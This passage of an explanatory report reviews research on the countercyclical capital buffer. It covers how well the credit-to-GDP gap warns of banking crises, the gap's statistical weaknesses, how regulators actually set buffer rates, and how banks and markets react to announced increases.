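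The published rates are less favourable than the illustrative ones. If 10% of quarters again fall before a crisis, Drehmann and Yetman's rates of 66% and 29% mean that 80% of alarms are false. That 10% may be a little low. If a country has a crisis every 20 to 25 years, as in the earlier work by Drehmann and colleagues, 12% to 15% of quarters fall in the three years before one, and 71% to 76% of alarms are false.

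These are shares of quarters, and quarters with an alarm come in clusters. The 180 false alarms in the example could be nine five-year episodes, like Germany's from 1997 to 2001. A country would then see few separate false alarms, but each would last long enough for people to notice that no crisis had followed.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. By Drehmann and Juselius's reasoning, the authority should raise the buffer when the probability of a crisis times the damage the buffer would prevent exceeds the buffer's cost. Drehmann and Yetman put the typical cost of a systemic crisis at one year's GDP or more. If a buffer would prevent a twentieth of that, or 5% of GDP, and 31% of alarms are correct, as in the first example, acting on an alarm pays as long as the buffer costs less than about 1.5% of GDP.

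Nobody knows these costs well. In simulations by Drehmann and Juselius, realistic values for them could justify almost any attitude, from caring only about missed crises to caring only about false alarms. They therefore prefer the area under the curve, which doesn't require choosing how to weigh the two errors. In their model, if an indicator carries no information, the best policy is to require the extra capital either always or never, and always requiring it is the same as having a higher minimum.

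### Early and steady signals

An authority that has to give notice needs an indicator whose signals are well timed and stable as well as accurate. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) turned policymakers' practical needs into statistical tests of timing and stability. In the study's 2012 draft, a signal had to come one to five years before a crisis and then stay on.

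The area under the curve was calculated separately for each quarter before a crisis instead of once for the whole period. The credit-to-GDP gap, which performed steadily, and the debt service ratio, which performed best late in the period, both beat the other two candidates. The gap between property prices and their trend worked best two to three years before a crisis and then quickly became less useful, and GDP growth was unreliable throughout.

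In the draft, the areas under the ROC curve for the credit gap and the debt service ratio were close to 1. Drehmann and Yetman later found an area of only 0.77 for the credit gap. Their study covers more years and more economies, including more emerging markets, and dates some crises differently. The drop is a reason not to rely on the early figures.

Drehmann and Juselius found that the most consistent signals come from variables that move slowly and smoothly. Such a variable rarely gives an alarm that lasts only one quarter, but when it is wrong, it stays wrong for years, as it did in Germany and Australia.

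### Alarms that later data take back

An authority has to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap from the data available at the time, and the result differs from the gap calculated later with fuller data. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the gap from each of 63 successive versions of the American credit and GDP data, as an official would have done at the time, and compared the results with the gap calculated from all data up to the end of 2010.

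The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Nearly all of the revision came from re-estimating the end of the trend, where the filter has only past data, rather than from changes to the credit and GDP figures. As data for new quarters are added, the estimate of the trend three years ago changes, and so does the gap for that date.

Edge and Meisenzahl counted an alarm whenever the gap was in the highest tenth of its readings to date. The share of alarms that later data confirmed varied with the method used to estimate the trend, but it was never above 40%. With most methods, including the standard filter, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed ones. Two of the false alarms came in late 2001 and the second quarter of 2003.

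Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated the effects of a buffer at those two dates. Large American banks had capital only slightly above what regulators required, so an increase would have left many of them short. A buffer of half a percentage point in 2001 would have produced a shortfall of $2.1 billion. A buffer of two points in 2003, with banks keeping one further point as a precaution, would have produced a shortfall of $67.3 billion. They cite an estimate that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital. At that rate, the 2003 shortfall would have reduced lending by about $125 billion while the economy was still recovering from a recession. They expected loan interest rates to rise only modestly.

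The year's notice before a buffer increase takes effect gives an authority a chance to cancel it if it proves mistaken. But the standard filter's revisions in the first year are modest. If most of the correction comes later, the authority will still think the increase is justified when it becomes binding.

The main reply is that the gap should be judged by whether the figure available at the time warned of crises, regardless of how later data change it. Drehmann and Yetman regard every gap as just an indicator, because no theory defines the true trend. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had also stressed that the gap is only one possible indicator of excessive credit.

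Whether the two American alarms were false depends on the standard. Edge and Meisenzahl count both as false because the gap, as calculated later, was not unusually high at those dates. By Drehmann and Juselius's standard, the 2003 alarm was correct, because it came 17 quarters before the 2007 crisis, within their five-year limit. The 2001 alarm came 23 quarters before the crisis, which is too early for that limit, and both alarms were too early for Drehmann and Yetman's three-year window.

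So the reply supports using the gap to warn of crises. It is weaker support for using the gap to measure how excessive credit is today, which the buffer guide needs because it turns each point of gap into a higher rate. Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, confirmed the problem in 26 countries between 1971 and 2018 and called it serious and pervasive. They also found that the errors persist, so an authority can partly predict them from past errors and correct for them.

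### Rising because GDP falls

Repullo and Saurina object that the gap tends to move against GDP growth, which happens because GDP is the ratio's denominator. If credit stays at 150 while a recession cuts GDP from 100 to 95, the ratio rises from 150% to about 158%. The gap widens by almost eight points, less any rise in the trend, which is nearly the whole difference between a gap that gives a guide of zero and one that gives a guide of 2.5%.

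The Basel Committee knew that the credit-to-GDP guide can rise purely because GDP has slowed or shrunk. It warned authorities that following the guide may be wrong in that case, and left the decision to their judgement.

Dividing credit by population and adjusting it for inflation, as some economists do, could remove the problem because GDP plays no part. Drehmann and Yetman tested this measure and found that it predicted crises less well than credit divided by GDP under nearly every method and at most horizons. When they calculated the gaps by regression, using only the data up to each date, dividing by GDP instead of population raised the area under the curve by 0.11 on average. So far, then, dividing by GDP has given better predictions overall, despite the known error it introduces in recessions.

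### Is the filter any better than a ruler?

Hamilton and Leff (2020) criticized the trend itself in *Measuring the Credit Gap*. They showed that with the smoothing parameter λ at 400,000 and a few decades of data, the Hodrick-Prescott filter produces a trend very close to a straight line. When they replaced it with a straight line, refitted each quarter, the predictions were if anything slightly better.

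A straight line describes the behavior of credit poorly. Hamilton and Leff tested whether the credit-to-GDP ratio in 42 countries tends to return to a steady line or wanders without one. They could rule out wandering at the usual 5% level only for the United States. When a wandering series rises and then happens to fall, the fall looks predictable afterwards, because any line through the whole period lies below the peak. The filter can therefore create a cycle that isn't in the data.

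Hamilton and Leff also questioned the choice of λ. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott had set it at 1,600 for GDP because they expected the cycle to move by around 5% in a quarter and the trend by around an eighth of a percent, and the square of the ratio between them is 1,600. By the same reasoning, a λ of 400,000 means that the trend moves by less than 0.008% when the cycle moves by 5%, which Hamilton and Leff found hard to defend.

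The remaining support for the value of 400,000 is that it worked in tests against past crises. But researchers had picked it because it worked on much of the same data, so Hamilton and Leff doubted that later tests on those crises were independent. Their simplest alternative was the growth of the credit-to-GDP ratio over five years, which needs no filter. It did about as well as the gap, slightly worse in tests starting in 1980 and slightly better in tests starting in 1995.

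They were answering a 2018 version of Drehmann and Yetman's paper, which had defended the filter. In the 2021 version, Drehmann and Yetman agree with the conceptual criticisms and treat the choice as purely empirical. Their main alternative to the filter was James Hamilton's method, which uses a regression to predict today's ratio from its values several years ago (about seven in their preferred version) and takes the unpredicted part as the gap.

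The results depended on how the regression was estimated. It did badly when estimated separately for each country. One reason, which Hamilton and Leff had already pointed out, is that the first American regression in the 2018 test had only 18 observations for five coefficients. Drehmann and Yetman add that the method has an end-point problem of its own. During a boom, the regression adapts to fast credit growth and predicts more of it, so the unpredicted part stays small, as happened with the American data in the early 2000s.

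A single regression pooling all countries beat the filter only slightly. The area under the curve was 0.80 for the regression and 0.77 for the filter, a difference that was not statistically significant. In normal times, the regression's false alarm rate was two to three percentage points lower. Over ten years, that means one fewer wrong quarter, when either method is wrong in about 12. The regression's advantage was larger and statistically significant after 2000, so an authority starting today might reasonably prefer it, though it would still be wrong about as often as the filter.

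Other data may help more than a different filter. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found useful information in household debt and in debt that a country's residents owe abroad or in foreign currency. Beltran and colleagues also note that several studies predicted crises more accurately by combining indicators, though differences in national statistics can make the combinations hard to compare between countries.

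### Almost 150 years of crises

Most of these tests rely on the same few decades. Kauko and Tölö's *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (2020) uses yearly bank loan data from 17 countries, going back to 1870 for many of them. It leaves Germany and Japan out of most calculations because wartime inflation wiped out old debts there. It tries a very large number of values for λ and tests how well the gap produced by each one predicts a crisis one to three years ahead. The last column gives the quarterly equivalent of the best λ.

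| Crises | Area with standard λ | Area with best λ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.61 | 0.63 | about 26,000 |
| Before the Second World War | 0.61 | 0.63 | about 18,000 |
| 1960–1990 | 0.74 | 0.79 | about 102,000 |
| After 1980 | 0.77 | 0.78 | about 230,000 |

The gap's good results come mostly from recent decades. For crises after 1980, Kauko and Tölö get the same 0.77 as Drehmann and Yetman. Over the whole period, the standard gap reaches only 0.61, which is closer to chance than to 0.77. Using the best λ instead of the standard one hardly helps, and the difference is statistically significant only for 1960–1990. A second test, which puts both gaps in the same equation, favours the lower λ more clearly over the whole period, but not for recent decades.

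Credit may have become a more important cause of crises as financial systems grew, in which case the recent figure is the relevant one. Or the recent figure may depend heavily on a single event. Half of the 24 postwar crises in the data began in 2007 or 2008, and Kauko and Tölö regard these as one crisis that appeared in many countries. An indicator that predicts that one crisis is counted as correct 12 times. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the world has had only one crisis of this kind since the war.

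### Why the gap goes quiet after a boom

Between 2015 and 2019, Britain, Spain, the United States and many other countries had negative gaps, so their buffer guides were zero, even though their debt was not low by historical standards. The gaps were negative because the earlier boom had raised the trend, which kept climbing after credit had stopped rising.

Suppose credit is 100% of GDP for 20 years, rises by five points a year to 150% over the next ten, and then falls to 135% over another ten. The trend at each date is a straight line fitted to all the data so far, a method Hamilton and Leff found to be close to the standard filter.

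| | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the boom | 150 | 128 | 22 |
| Ten years later | 135 | 147 | −12 |

Credit is still 35 percentage points of GDP higher than before the boom, but the gap is well below zero because the trend line now includes the boom years and projects further growth. If a second boom as fast as the first starts at this point, the gap takes nearly three and a half years to rise above 2, compared with five months in the first boom. An authority that waited for the guide would lose three years of lead time, and a boom that ended within three years would never set off the trigger.

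Japan had a persistently negative credit-to-GDP gap before the other countries did. The gap averaged about −15 percentage points more than a decade after the country's 1992 crisis, and it was still negative when the 2008 crisis spread from abroad.

The negative gaps of 2015–19 were not necessarily wrong. Britain, Spain and the United States had no systemic banking crisis in those years, so the zero guides do not count as missed crises. But a reading of −12 is a poor measure of how much debt people can bear, and it hides the first years of any new boom. A lower λ, such as the one Kauko and Tölö favour, would let the trend adjust downwards sooner after a bust, but it would also let the trend adjust upwards sooner during a boom, making the gap smaller just when the authority needs to see it.

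## Do regulators follow the indicator?

Regulators mostly do not follow the indicator. Since the buffer came into use, the rates they set have had almost no statistical relation to the buffer guide. When they departed from the guide, they often set a higher rate. In Europe, the average rate between 2015 and 2023 was nearly twice the average guide.

### What guided discretion requires

Guided discretion leaves the final choice of rate to the authority, and the Basel Committee's 2010 guidance gives five principles for that choice. Decisions should serve the buffer's aim of protecting banks against the losses that can follow excessive credit growth. The guide is a useful common reference point but need not dominate the decision, and authorities should explain what information they used and how. They should keep in mind that the guide and other indicators can mislead. They should release the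 buffer promptly under stress. They should also treat the buffer as one tool among several, so a boom confined to mortgages might call for limits on mortgage lending instead.

Germany's framework is typical. According to the Bundesbank's *The countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* (2015), supervisors start with the guide, then look at supporting indicators such as property market data and private debt burdens before deciding on a rate.

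The duty to explain is also law in the EU, where authorities publish the credit-to-GDP ratio, the gap, the buffer guide and a justification for the rate they chose. This makes departures from the formula easy to see but does little to prevent them. The Basel principles don't say how much evidence a departure needs. An authority that keeps its rate at zero because "the gap overstates current risks" has given its reason, and nobody can check whether it was right until they see whether a crisis follows.

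### Who used the buffer before the pandemic?

In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) studied whether it matters who sets the buffer rate. They recorded whether the rate was above zero in 54 countries in each year from 2015 to 2019. Only Hong Kong, Norway and Sweden had a positive rate in 2015. By 2019, 14 countries did, six of them with rates above 1%.

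They then used a logit model, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with other variables. The credit-to-GDP gap made no significant difference to whether authorities used the buffer. On average, the gap was slightly lower where authorities were using the buffer (−7.9) than where they were not (−6.3). Authorities were more likely to use the buffer when credit had recently grown quickly. The state of the economy and the cost of the country's last banking crisis also seemed to matter.

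Edge and Liang focused mainly on financial stability committees, where the central bank, financial regulators and usually the finance ministry meet to discuss risks to the whole system. In their wider set of 58 countries, 47 had one, up from 12 before the 2007–09 crisis. Many of these committees can do little more than discuss risks. Edge and Liang grouped them by whether they had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting process and some real power, such as setting the buffer or requiring another agency to follow a recommendation or explain why not. Only 13 had all four.

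The table gives the model's probability that a country uses the buffer. "Faster credit growth" means growth one standard deviation above average in each of the two previous years.

| Type of committee | Average conditions | Faster credit growth | Only two member agencies | Five member agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest group | 21% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Weakest group | 7% | 18% | 18% | 3% |

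Two countries with the same credit growth could act quite differently. Countries with a strong committee were three times as likely to use the buffer, and they also responded more to a credit boom. Countries with more agencies on the committee were less likely to act, which Edge and Liang attribute to coordination problems. In Germany, a decision can involve three bodies. The central bank provides analysis to the committee, the committee can recommend a rate, and a separate supervisor sets it.

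The evidence for this effect is fairly thin because it depends on 14 countries that used the buffer. When Edge and Liang left Britain and France out of the strongest group, because those countries' committees set the rate themselves, the estimated effect shrank and fell just short of significance at the 10% level. Countries that suffered badly in 2008 might also be more eager to build strong committees and to use the buffer. Edge and Liang tried to account for this by including the cost of the crisis, and the effect remained, but a difference in attitudes is hard to measure. They take no position on whether the countries that used the buffer were right to do so.

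### House prices and bad loans

Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, similarly concluded that the gap does not seem to be crucial for decisions, even though it is the one indicator the rules single out. They call this a "CCyB puzzle." They found that authorities instead responded systematically to house prices and non-performing loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying), and that national institutions also mattered.

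Herz and Keller also used a logit model, with a sample of countries that had used the buffer at some point. This makes sense for studying what prompts an authority to act, but it leaves out the countries that never acted, which matter most for whether discretion leads to inaction. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, criticise this choice and also object that the model assumes unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to the indicators. If countries with cautious officials also happened to have fast-rising house prices, the model's estimate of the effect of house prices would include some of the effect of caution.

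### Nine years of European decisions

Döme and Sigmund use quarterly data from 2015 to 2023 for the EU, Norway and Iceland, including countries that never used the buffer. They count each rate from the day an authority announced it, because some announced increases never took effect. They compare this rate with the guide two or four quarters earlier, to allow for late data. If authorities followed the guide, the rate would be about one percentage point higher for each extra point on the guide. The estimated increase was −0.03 points with the two-quarter lag, with a standard error of 0.08, and practically zero with the four-quarter lag. The guide explained about 1% of the variation in rates.

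These results show that authorities do not follow the guide mechanically, but they are weaker evidence of how authorities react to a warning, because there were few warnings. Half of the gaps were below −16, and the guide was zero in at least three quarters of the observations. In those cases, an authority could depart from the guide only by setting a higher rate. The average rate over the period was 0.30%, while the average guide was 0.16%.

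The European Systemic Risk Board recommends also looking at other indicators, including property prices, loan growth, the current account and the strength of banks' balance sheets. Döme and Sigmund tested these and concluded that they don't drive decisions either, though their tables show some evidence of a link with loan growth. Loan growth had no significant effect when they compared each country with itself over time. But in the versions that also compared countries with one another, two-year growth in household loans that was ten percentage points faster was associated with a buffer rate 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher. This agrees with Edge and Liang's finding on credit growth. Döme and Sigmund did not reproduce Herz and Keller's result for house prices. Property prices relative to GDP had no significant effect in most versions, and in one, a wider property price gap was associated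 with a lower rate.

Two other factors explained more of the variation. The first was whether the country had a policy of holding the buffer above zero in ordinary times, known as a positive neutral rate. Countries with such a policy set rates about one percentage point higher than the others, and adding this factor to the guide raised the share of variation explained to 44%. This is nearly true by definition, since countries that have decided to hold a positive buffer will have higher buffers. The estimated rate for the other countries is more interesting, at about 0.08% when the guide is zero and hardly more when it is above zero.

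The other factor was who pays for bank supervision. Rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher where banks do not contribute to the supervisor's budget. Döme and Sigmund raise the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it. However, supervisors without bank funding also departed further from the guide, so if banks do have influence, it doesn't lead supervisors to disregard the guide. Sweden is the only country in the data where the government alone pays, and it has high capital requirements of many kinds, so it may account for part of the result.

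Authorities also differ in how they decide on the buffer. In a 2016 commentary for the European Systemic Risk Board, cited by Döme and Sigmund, Pekanov and Dierick found that EU countries were already using different methods and different extra indicators. The ECB (2019) reviewed decisions in the countries whose banks it supervises and found both common features and national differences.

### Would following the guide have paid for the 2008 bailouts?

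Döme and Sigmund also calculate that if EU countries had followed the guide before the 2007–08 crisis, banks would have had about €289 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006 (€287.5 billion in the detailed tables). EU governments spent about €240 billion on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017, so on these figures the extra capital could have covered all of that spending.

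The calculation multiplies each country's guide by its bank credit to the private sector and by the average risk weight of its banks' assets. But the country figures appear to contain a serious error. The table puts Hungarian bank credit at €11.3 trillion, nearly ten times Italy's, and Hungary therefore accounts for €182 billion of the total. The credit figure would make sense in forints, and the Danish, Swedish and Czech figures also look like amounts in national currency. The last column below converts these four at late-2006 exchange rates.

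| Country | Guide, end of 2006 | Extra capital as published (€ billion) | After conversion (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2.5% | 182.2 | 0.7 |
| Denmark | 2.5% | 25.8 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 1.25% | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Czech Republic | 1.84% | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Spain | 2.5% | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Italy | 2.5% | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Ireland | 2.5% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Portugal, Greece, France and Finland | 0.25% to 2.5% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
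| Total | | 287.5 | 61.5 |

With the conversion, the buffer would have provided about €61.5 billion, roughly a quarter of what governments spent. That amount would still have helped, but it no longer supports the claim that the guide would have made state support unnecessary.

The total also leaves out several countries with large bank rescues. Germany's guide would have been zero, and the Dutch and Belgian guides had fallen to zero by the end of 2005. Britain's would have been 1.84%, but the total excludes British capital because the data were missing. Including it would raise the total, perhaps by a lot given the size of Britain's banks.

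Even if the total capital had been large enough, it could have been in the wrong banks. Capital in Spanish banks can't absorb a German bank's losses on American mortgages. In Ireland the guide was at its maximum throughout 2004–06, yet the resulting €4.7 billion of capital is a small fraction of what the Irish government eventually put into its banks.

Döme and Sigmund describe their estimate as an upper bound, because it assumes that banks would have added the whole buffer on top of their existing capital. A bank with spare capital could have met some of the requirement without raising more. A higher requirement might also have slowed lending, which would have reduced the buffer and the later losses. The notice period makes little difference here, since most countries with large buffers had been at the maximum for years.

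Finally, the comparison covers only one crisis, on which the formula was known to do fairly well. Döme and Sigmund say that nearly all the countries with a positive guide in 2005–06 were then hit severely, including Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Finland, but Beltran and colleagues classed those four as false alarms. A full assessment would include what the buffer would have cost in countries like these.

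### The American zero

The United States has never set the buffer above zero. The Federal Reserve (2016) voted to keep it at zero in October 2016, a month after publishing its policy for using the buffer. regreport.info's *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%* (2019) reports that it did so again in March 2019, this time by four votes to one. The Federal Reserve (2020) announced the same decision in December 2020.

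The US countercyclical buffer rate was still zero in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), updated in July, says it has been zero since inception. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), from June, builds each bank's requirement from a minimum, a buffer based on stress tests and a surcharge for the most important banks. For JPMorgan Chase, these are 4.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%. They add up to its full requirement of 11.5%, so it includes no countercyclical buffer. The Board's 2026 voting record (Federal Reserve, 2026) runs to late October and lists no vote on the buffer.

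The most serious debate took place in 2018 and 2019. American Banker's *Lael Brainard* page lists reports of the Federal Reserve governor's push to use the buffer and of worries that it could unsettle financial markets. After the March 2019 vote, Gregg Gelzinis of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accused the Fed of ignoring the lessons of the crisis. He noted that its own financial stability report had described stretched asset prices and corporate debt near a 20-year high. According to bankregblog's *Activating the CCyB*, Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari has also called for activating the buffer more than once.

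Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, defended the zero rate in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2019) published later that March. At some point he also suggested that the Federal Reserve could raise the floor of the stress-test buffer instead, according to American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work*. That opinion piece argues that the Federal Reserve can never raise the countercyclical buffer without harm, because an increase tells markets that officials see heightened risk. If so, the buffer is hardest to use when it is needed most. But European authorities have raised theirs many times, as the piece acknowledges. Some of them present the buffer as something banks build because times are good, which makes an increase less alarming.

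Between 2015 and 2019, the Federal Reserve's buffer rate matched the Basel guide, which was zero because the American gap was negative. The Fed's critics wanted it to use more discretion. The American rules also make inaction easy, since a zero rate continues by itself while a positive one lapses unless the Board renews it.

### Does discretion cause delay?

One explanation for low buffer rates is that officials tend to put off unpopular decisions. Edge and Liang call this policy inertia, which they define as "less willingness to take pre-emptive actions given uncertainty about future risks". Others call it inaction bias. Raising the buffer brings immediate complaints from banks and perhaps slightly more expensive loans. The benefit is a milder crisis years later, if at all, and nobody can observe how much worse the crisis would have been otherwise. During a boom, borrowers, banks and home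 owners are doing well and have little reason to thank an official who tries to slow it down.

If this is the problem, the standard remedies are to give the decision to a body with a longer time horizon than politicians have or to bind the decision-maker with a rule.

Evidence is mixed on whether the choice of authority affects how readily regulators act. The International Monetary Fund has recommended a prominent role for central banks, partly because they can shield decisions from political pressure. Edge and Liang cite a 2013 study of 39 countries by Lim and colleagues, which found some evidence that authorities reacted faster to credit booms where the central bank had a stronger role. But for the countercyclical buffer, Edge and Liang found no difference between central banks and separate bank supervisors. Where the finance ministry or a stability committee set the rate, the probability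 of using the buffer was much higher, at 45% to 50%. Only six countries had this arrangement, so the estimate is uncertain, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if political involvement were the main cause of delay. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new responsibility has to set up a process for assessing risks, whereas an existing supervisor can fit the buffer in among its other duties.

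The case for a binding rule is that it doesn't depend on regulators' willingness to make unpopular decisions. If the guide had been binding, Spain and Ireland would have had the full buffer for years before 2008, despite the popularity of their housing booms. But a binding rule would also repeat the indicator's errors. From 2015 to 2019, it would have led to more inaction by keeping the buffer at zero in most of Europe and in the United States. It would also have forced authorities to act on every false alarm.

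A weaker rule could make the guide's rate the default, so that it took effect unless the authority published reasons for a different one. At present, an authority that does nothing usually keeps its existing rate, which is zero for a new tool. Under the new default, keeping the old rate when the guide gave a different one would be as visible as changing it, but the rule would still need an indicator worth following by default.

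### Or does it filter out bad signals?

The other explanation is that officials were right to ignore the guide because it was unreliable. Most of its alarms are false, and the boom before 2008 distorted the trend for years afterwards. Edge and Liang note that many countries raised the buffer despite gaps below 2 percentage points, and that gaps seem less helpful for spotting excessive credit since the crisis. An authority that looked at credit growth instead was following the Basel principles, which call for watching for misleading signals.

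The European averages fit this explanation better than simple inertia, since officials set higher rates than the formula gave. But the averages combine two different groups. Countries with a positive neutral rate had decided in advance to hold a buffer without waiting for a warning. The others mostly stayed near zero regardless of the guide, which could be good judgement or habit.

Filtering alone doesn't easily explain the findings on institutions. If decisions depended only on the data, the number of agencies on a committee and who pays the supervisor shouldn't matter. Edge and Liang's estimates suggest that they matter a good deal. The estimates don't show which committees were right, since the strong ones may have acted too often rather than the weak ones too rarely. But they are a reason to think that at least some of the variation comes from willingness to act and not from better information.

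### What would settle it?

The most direct test would be to examine cases where the authority set the buffer differently from the guide. If officials are good at telling when the guide is wrong, crises should be rare after they override a signal to raise the buffer, and more common after they raise it without a signal. If they are just slow to act, crises should follow the signals they override about as often as other signals.

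This test would need many crises to be reliable. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are correct and that officials override 20 alarms. If they had no skill, an average of five of those alarms would be followed by crises. If only two were, the officials would seem to have shown good judgement, but two or fewer would happen by luck about 9% of the time. Banking crises also tend to hit many countries at once, so 20 overridden alarms provide less evidence than 20 independent trials would. The pandemic doesn't help much either, because it had nothing to do with credit growth. A country that had already built a buffer was lucky in its timing, even if it had good reasons for building one.

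A quicker way to tell judgement from inertia would be to use the explanations that authorities already have to publish, which Döme and Sigmund propose analysing systematically. An authority that reports low risks and leaves the rate at zero is exercising judgement, though it may be mistaken, while one that reports rising risks for several quarters and still does nothing looks more like a case of inertia. Gelzinis's complaint about the Federal Reserve is an informal version of this test. The complaint isn't conclusive, because the Federal Reserve had said it would act only when vulnerabilities were "meaningfully above normal", and a reading can be high without meeting that standard. The test would work better if authorities said beforehand which readings would make them raise the rate. Another weakness is that officials can learn to write cautious reports that never oblige them to act.

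Changes within a country would provide better evidence on willingness to act. If a government moved the decision from a supervisor to a strong committee, and the rate then rose although credit conditions had not changed, the data could hardly explain the rise. Edge and Liang had only five years of decisions and treated each country's institutions as fixed, so they had to compare countries with one another. A longer record that included some reforms would allow comparisons within countries.

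## What happens during the notice period?

The Basel Committee expected banks to react as soon as an authority announces an increase in the buffer, and they seem to do so when pricing loans. Researchers know much less about when banks build the capital. A shock can also arrive during the notice period, before the new rate is binding, as happened in Britain in 2016 and in several European countries in 2020.

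### Swiss banks raised mortgage rates early

Switzerland activated its buffer on 13 February 2013, before any other country. It covered only mortgages on homes in Switzerland. Banks needed extra capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted mortgages by 1 September, so they had about six and a half months. In January 2014 the authorities raised the rate to 2%, again with about half a year's notice.

Basten and Koch (2015), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, studied the effect using data from Comparis, a Swiss price comparison website. A household paid 148 francs and described its finances and the property. The website then sent the request to several banks without the household's name, and each bank replied with a binding offer or a rejection. All the banks saw the same information, so differences between their offers came from the banks, not the borrower. Basten and Koch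 measured how these differences changed after 13 February.

Banks with less spare capital than the median raised their rates by 2.72 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other banks. Banks with an unusually large mortgage book for their capital raised theirs by 5.57 basis points more than banks that were less specialised. As a check, Basten and Koch looked at banks with many liquid assets, which the buffer should not have affected differently, and found no significant change.

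These amounts are small, but so was the cost of the buffer. On a million-franc mortgage with the average risk weight of 40%, a bank needed 4,000 francs more capital. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than debt, the extra cost to the bank is 400 francs a year, or 4 basis points. The mortgage specialists raised their rates by more than this relative to their competitors. Basten and Koch explain that the buffer also applied to existing mortgages, whose rates banks could not easily change, so new customers paid part of the buffer's cost on old loans.

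Banks almost certainly began changing their offers during the notice period, although the study does not estimate separate effects for the announcement and the deadline. It compares offers before the announcement with all offers after it, up to 24 October, and 200 of the 253 days in the second period came before the deadline of 1 September. If banks had changed nothing until then, and offers were spread evenly over time, the specialists' relative increase in the last 53 days would have had to be about 27 basis points to produce the average of 5.57 basis points. That is hard to believe when the estimated cost was 4 basis points.

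The reason for the increase is less clear. Banks may have taken the announcement as an official warning that mortgages were riskier than they had thought, and charged more to cover that risk rather than the cost of holding more capital. Basten and Koch could not test this. Their method compares banks with one another, so it also would not detect an increase that all banks made together.

Banks made offers in 91% of their replies after the announcement, compared with 89% before it, so they did not respond by turning customers away. The published version of the study, *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (2020), also finds no explicit rationing, and estimates that the more exposed banks raised prices by an extra eight basis points. These banks' mortgage lending then grew more slowly and they rebuilt their spare capital, but mortgage growth in the whole market did not slow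 significantly.

Some of the adjustment took place outside the mortgage market. *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (Auer, Matyunina and Ongena, 2022) found that the buffer was associated with faster growth in banks' commercial lending. Smaller and riskier businesses gained the most credit but paid higher interest rates and other charges.

### Debt insurance and share prices

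Aldasoro and colleagues compared how banks' use of credit default swaps changed when the authority announced a buffer increase and when the increase took effect. They found that a one-percentage-point increase reduced the uninsured share of a loan by about 53 percentage points when it took effect, and by less at the announcement. If the effect is proportional, a typical quarter-point increase would reduce the uninsured share by about 13 percentage points.

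The difference from the Swiss result makes sense. The Swiss data were for ten-year mortgages, mostly at a fixed rate. A bank that made such a loan in March would still have it in September and for years afterwards, so it had to include the buffer's cost in the price from the start. A bank can buy a swap quickly and pays for it as long as it keeps it, so it has little reason to buy one a year early.

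Cancelled increases may also have weakened the measured reaction to announcements. Aldasoro and colleagues note that many announced increases never took effect, most notably in the run-up to the pandemic. A bank that bought protection early for one of these increases would have paid for something it did not need.

Investors react within days or weeks. Couaillier and Henricot found in *How Do Markets React to Tighter Bank Capital Requirements?* that increases in the buffer lower the cost of insuring the affected banks' debt, which suggests that investors expect those banks to be safer. In an early draft of *The Effects of Macroprudential Policy Announcements on Systemic Risk* (2022), Bluwstein and Patozi report that unexpected tightening in Britain substantially reduced systemic risk in the short run.

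Cuijpers (2026), in *Bank valuation and macroprudential capital buffers*, studied how bank share prices respond to announcements about all kinds of capital buffers, including the countercyclical one. A stricter buffer should hurt shareholders, who may receive smaller dividends, and help the bank's lenders. Cuijpers therefore counted an announcement as an unexpected tightening if the bank's share price and the cost of insuring its debt both fell, and as an unexpected loosening if both rose. Of the 538 pairs of a bank and an announcement, 143 counted as surprises.

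After an unexpected tightening, the market value of the 20 large European banks in the sample fell relative to their book value for a few days, then rose over the following weeks to higher than it would have been without the tightening. The method selects tightenings by a fall in the share price, which partly explains the initial fall but not the later rise. The rise is evidence against the common argument from banks that higher buffers reduce their value. It does not show when the banks raised the capital, because investors can respond to what they expect a bank to do.

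### Did banks with spare capital need the year?

*The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024) covers 170 banks in 25 EU countries from 2013 to 2020. Increases in the buffer reduced lending only for a short time, and only at the banks with the least spare capital. These banks later raised enough capital to restore their previous margin above the requirement, and the effect on lending faded. Some banks with plenty of spare capital tended to lend more after a while.

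A bank with enough spare capital can meet a higher requirement on the day of the announcement. It may then raise more, depending on how large a cushion it wants to keep. *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a different requirement, the surcharge on banks that are important to their own country's financial system. Supervisors impose the surcharge on banks above a certain threshold, so researchers can compare banks just above it with banks just below. On average, banks covered about half of the higher requirement by letting their spare capital shrink.

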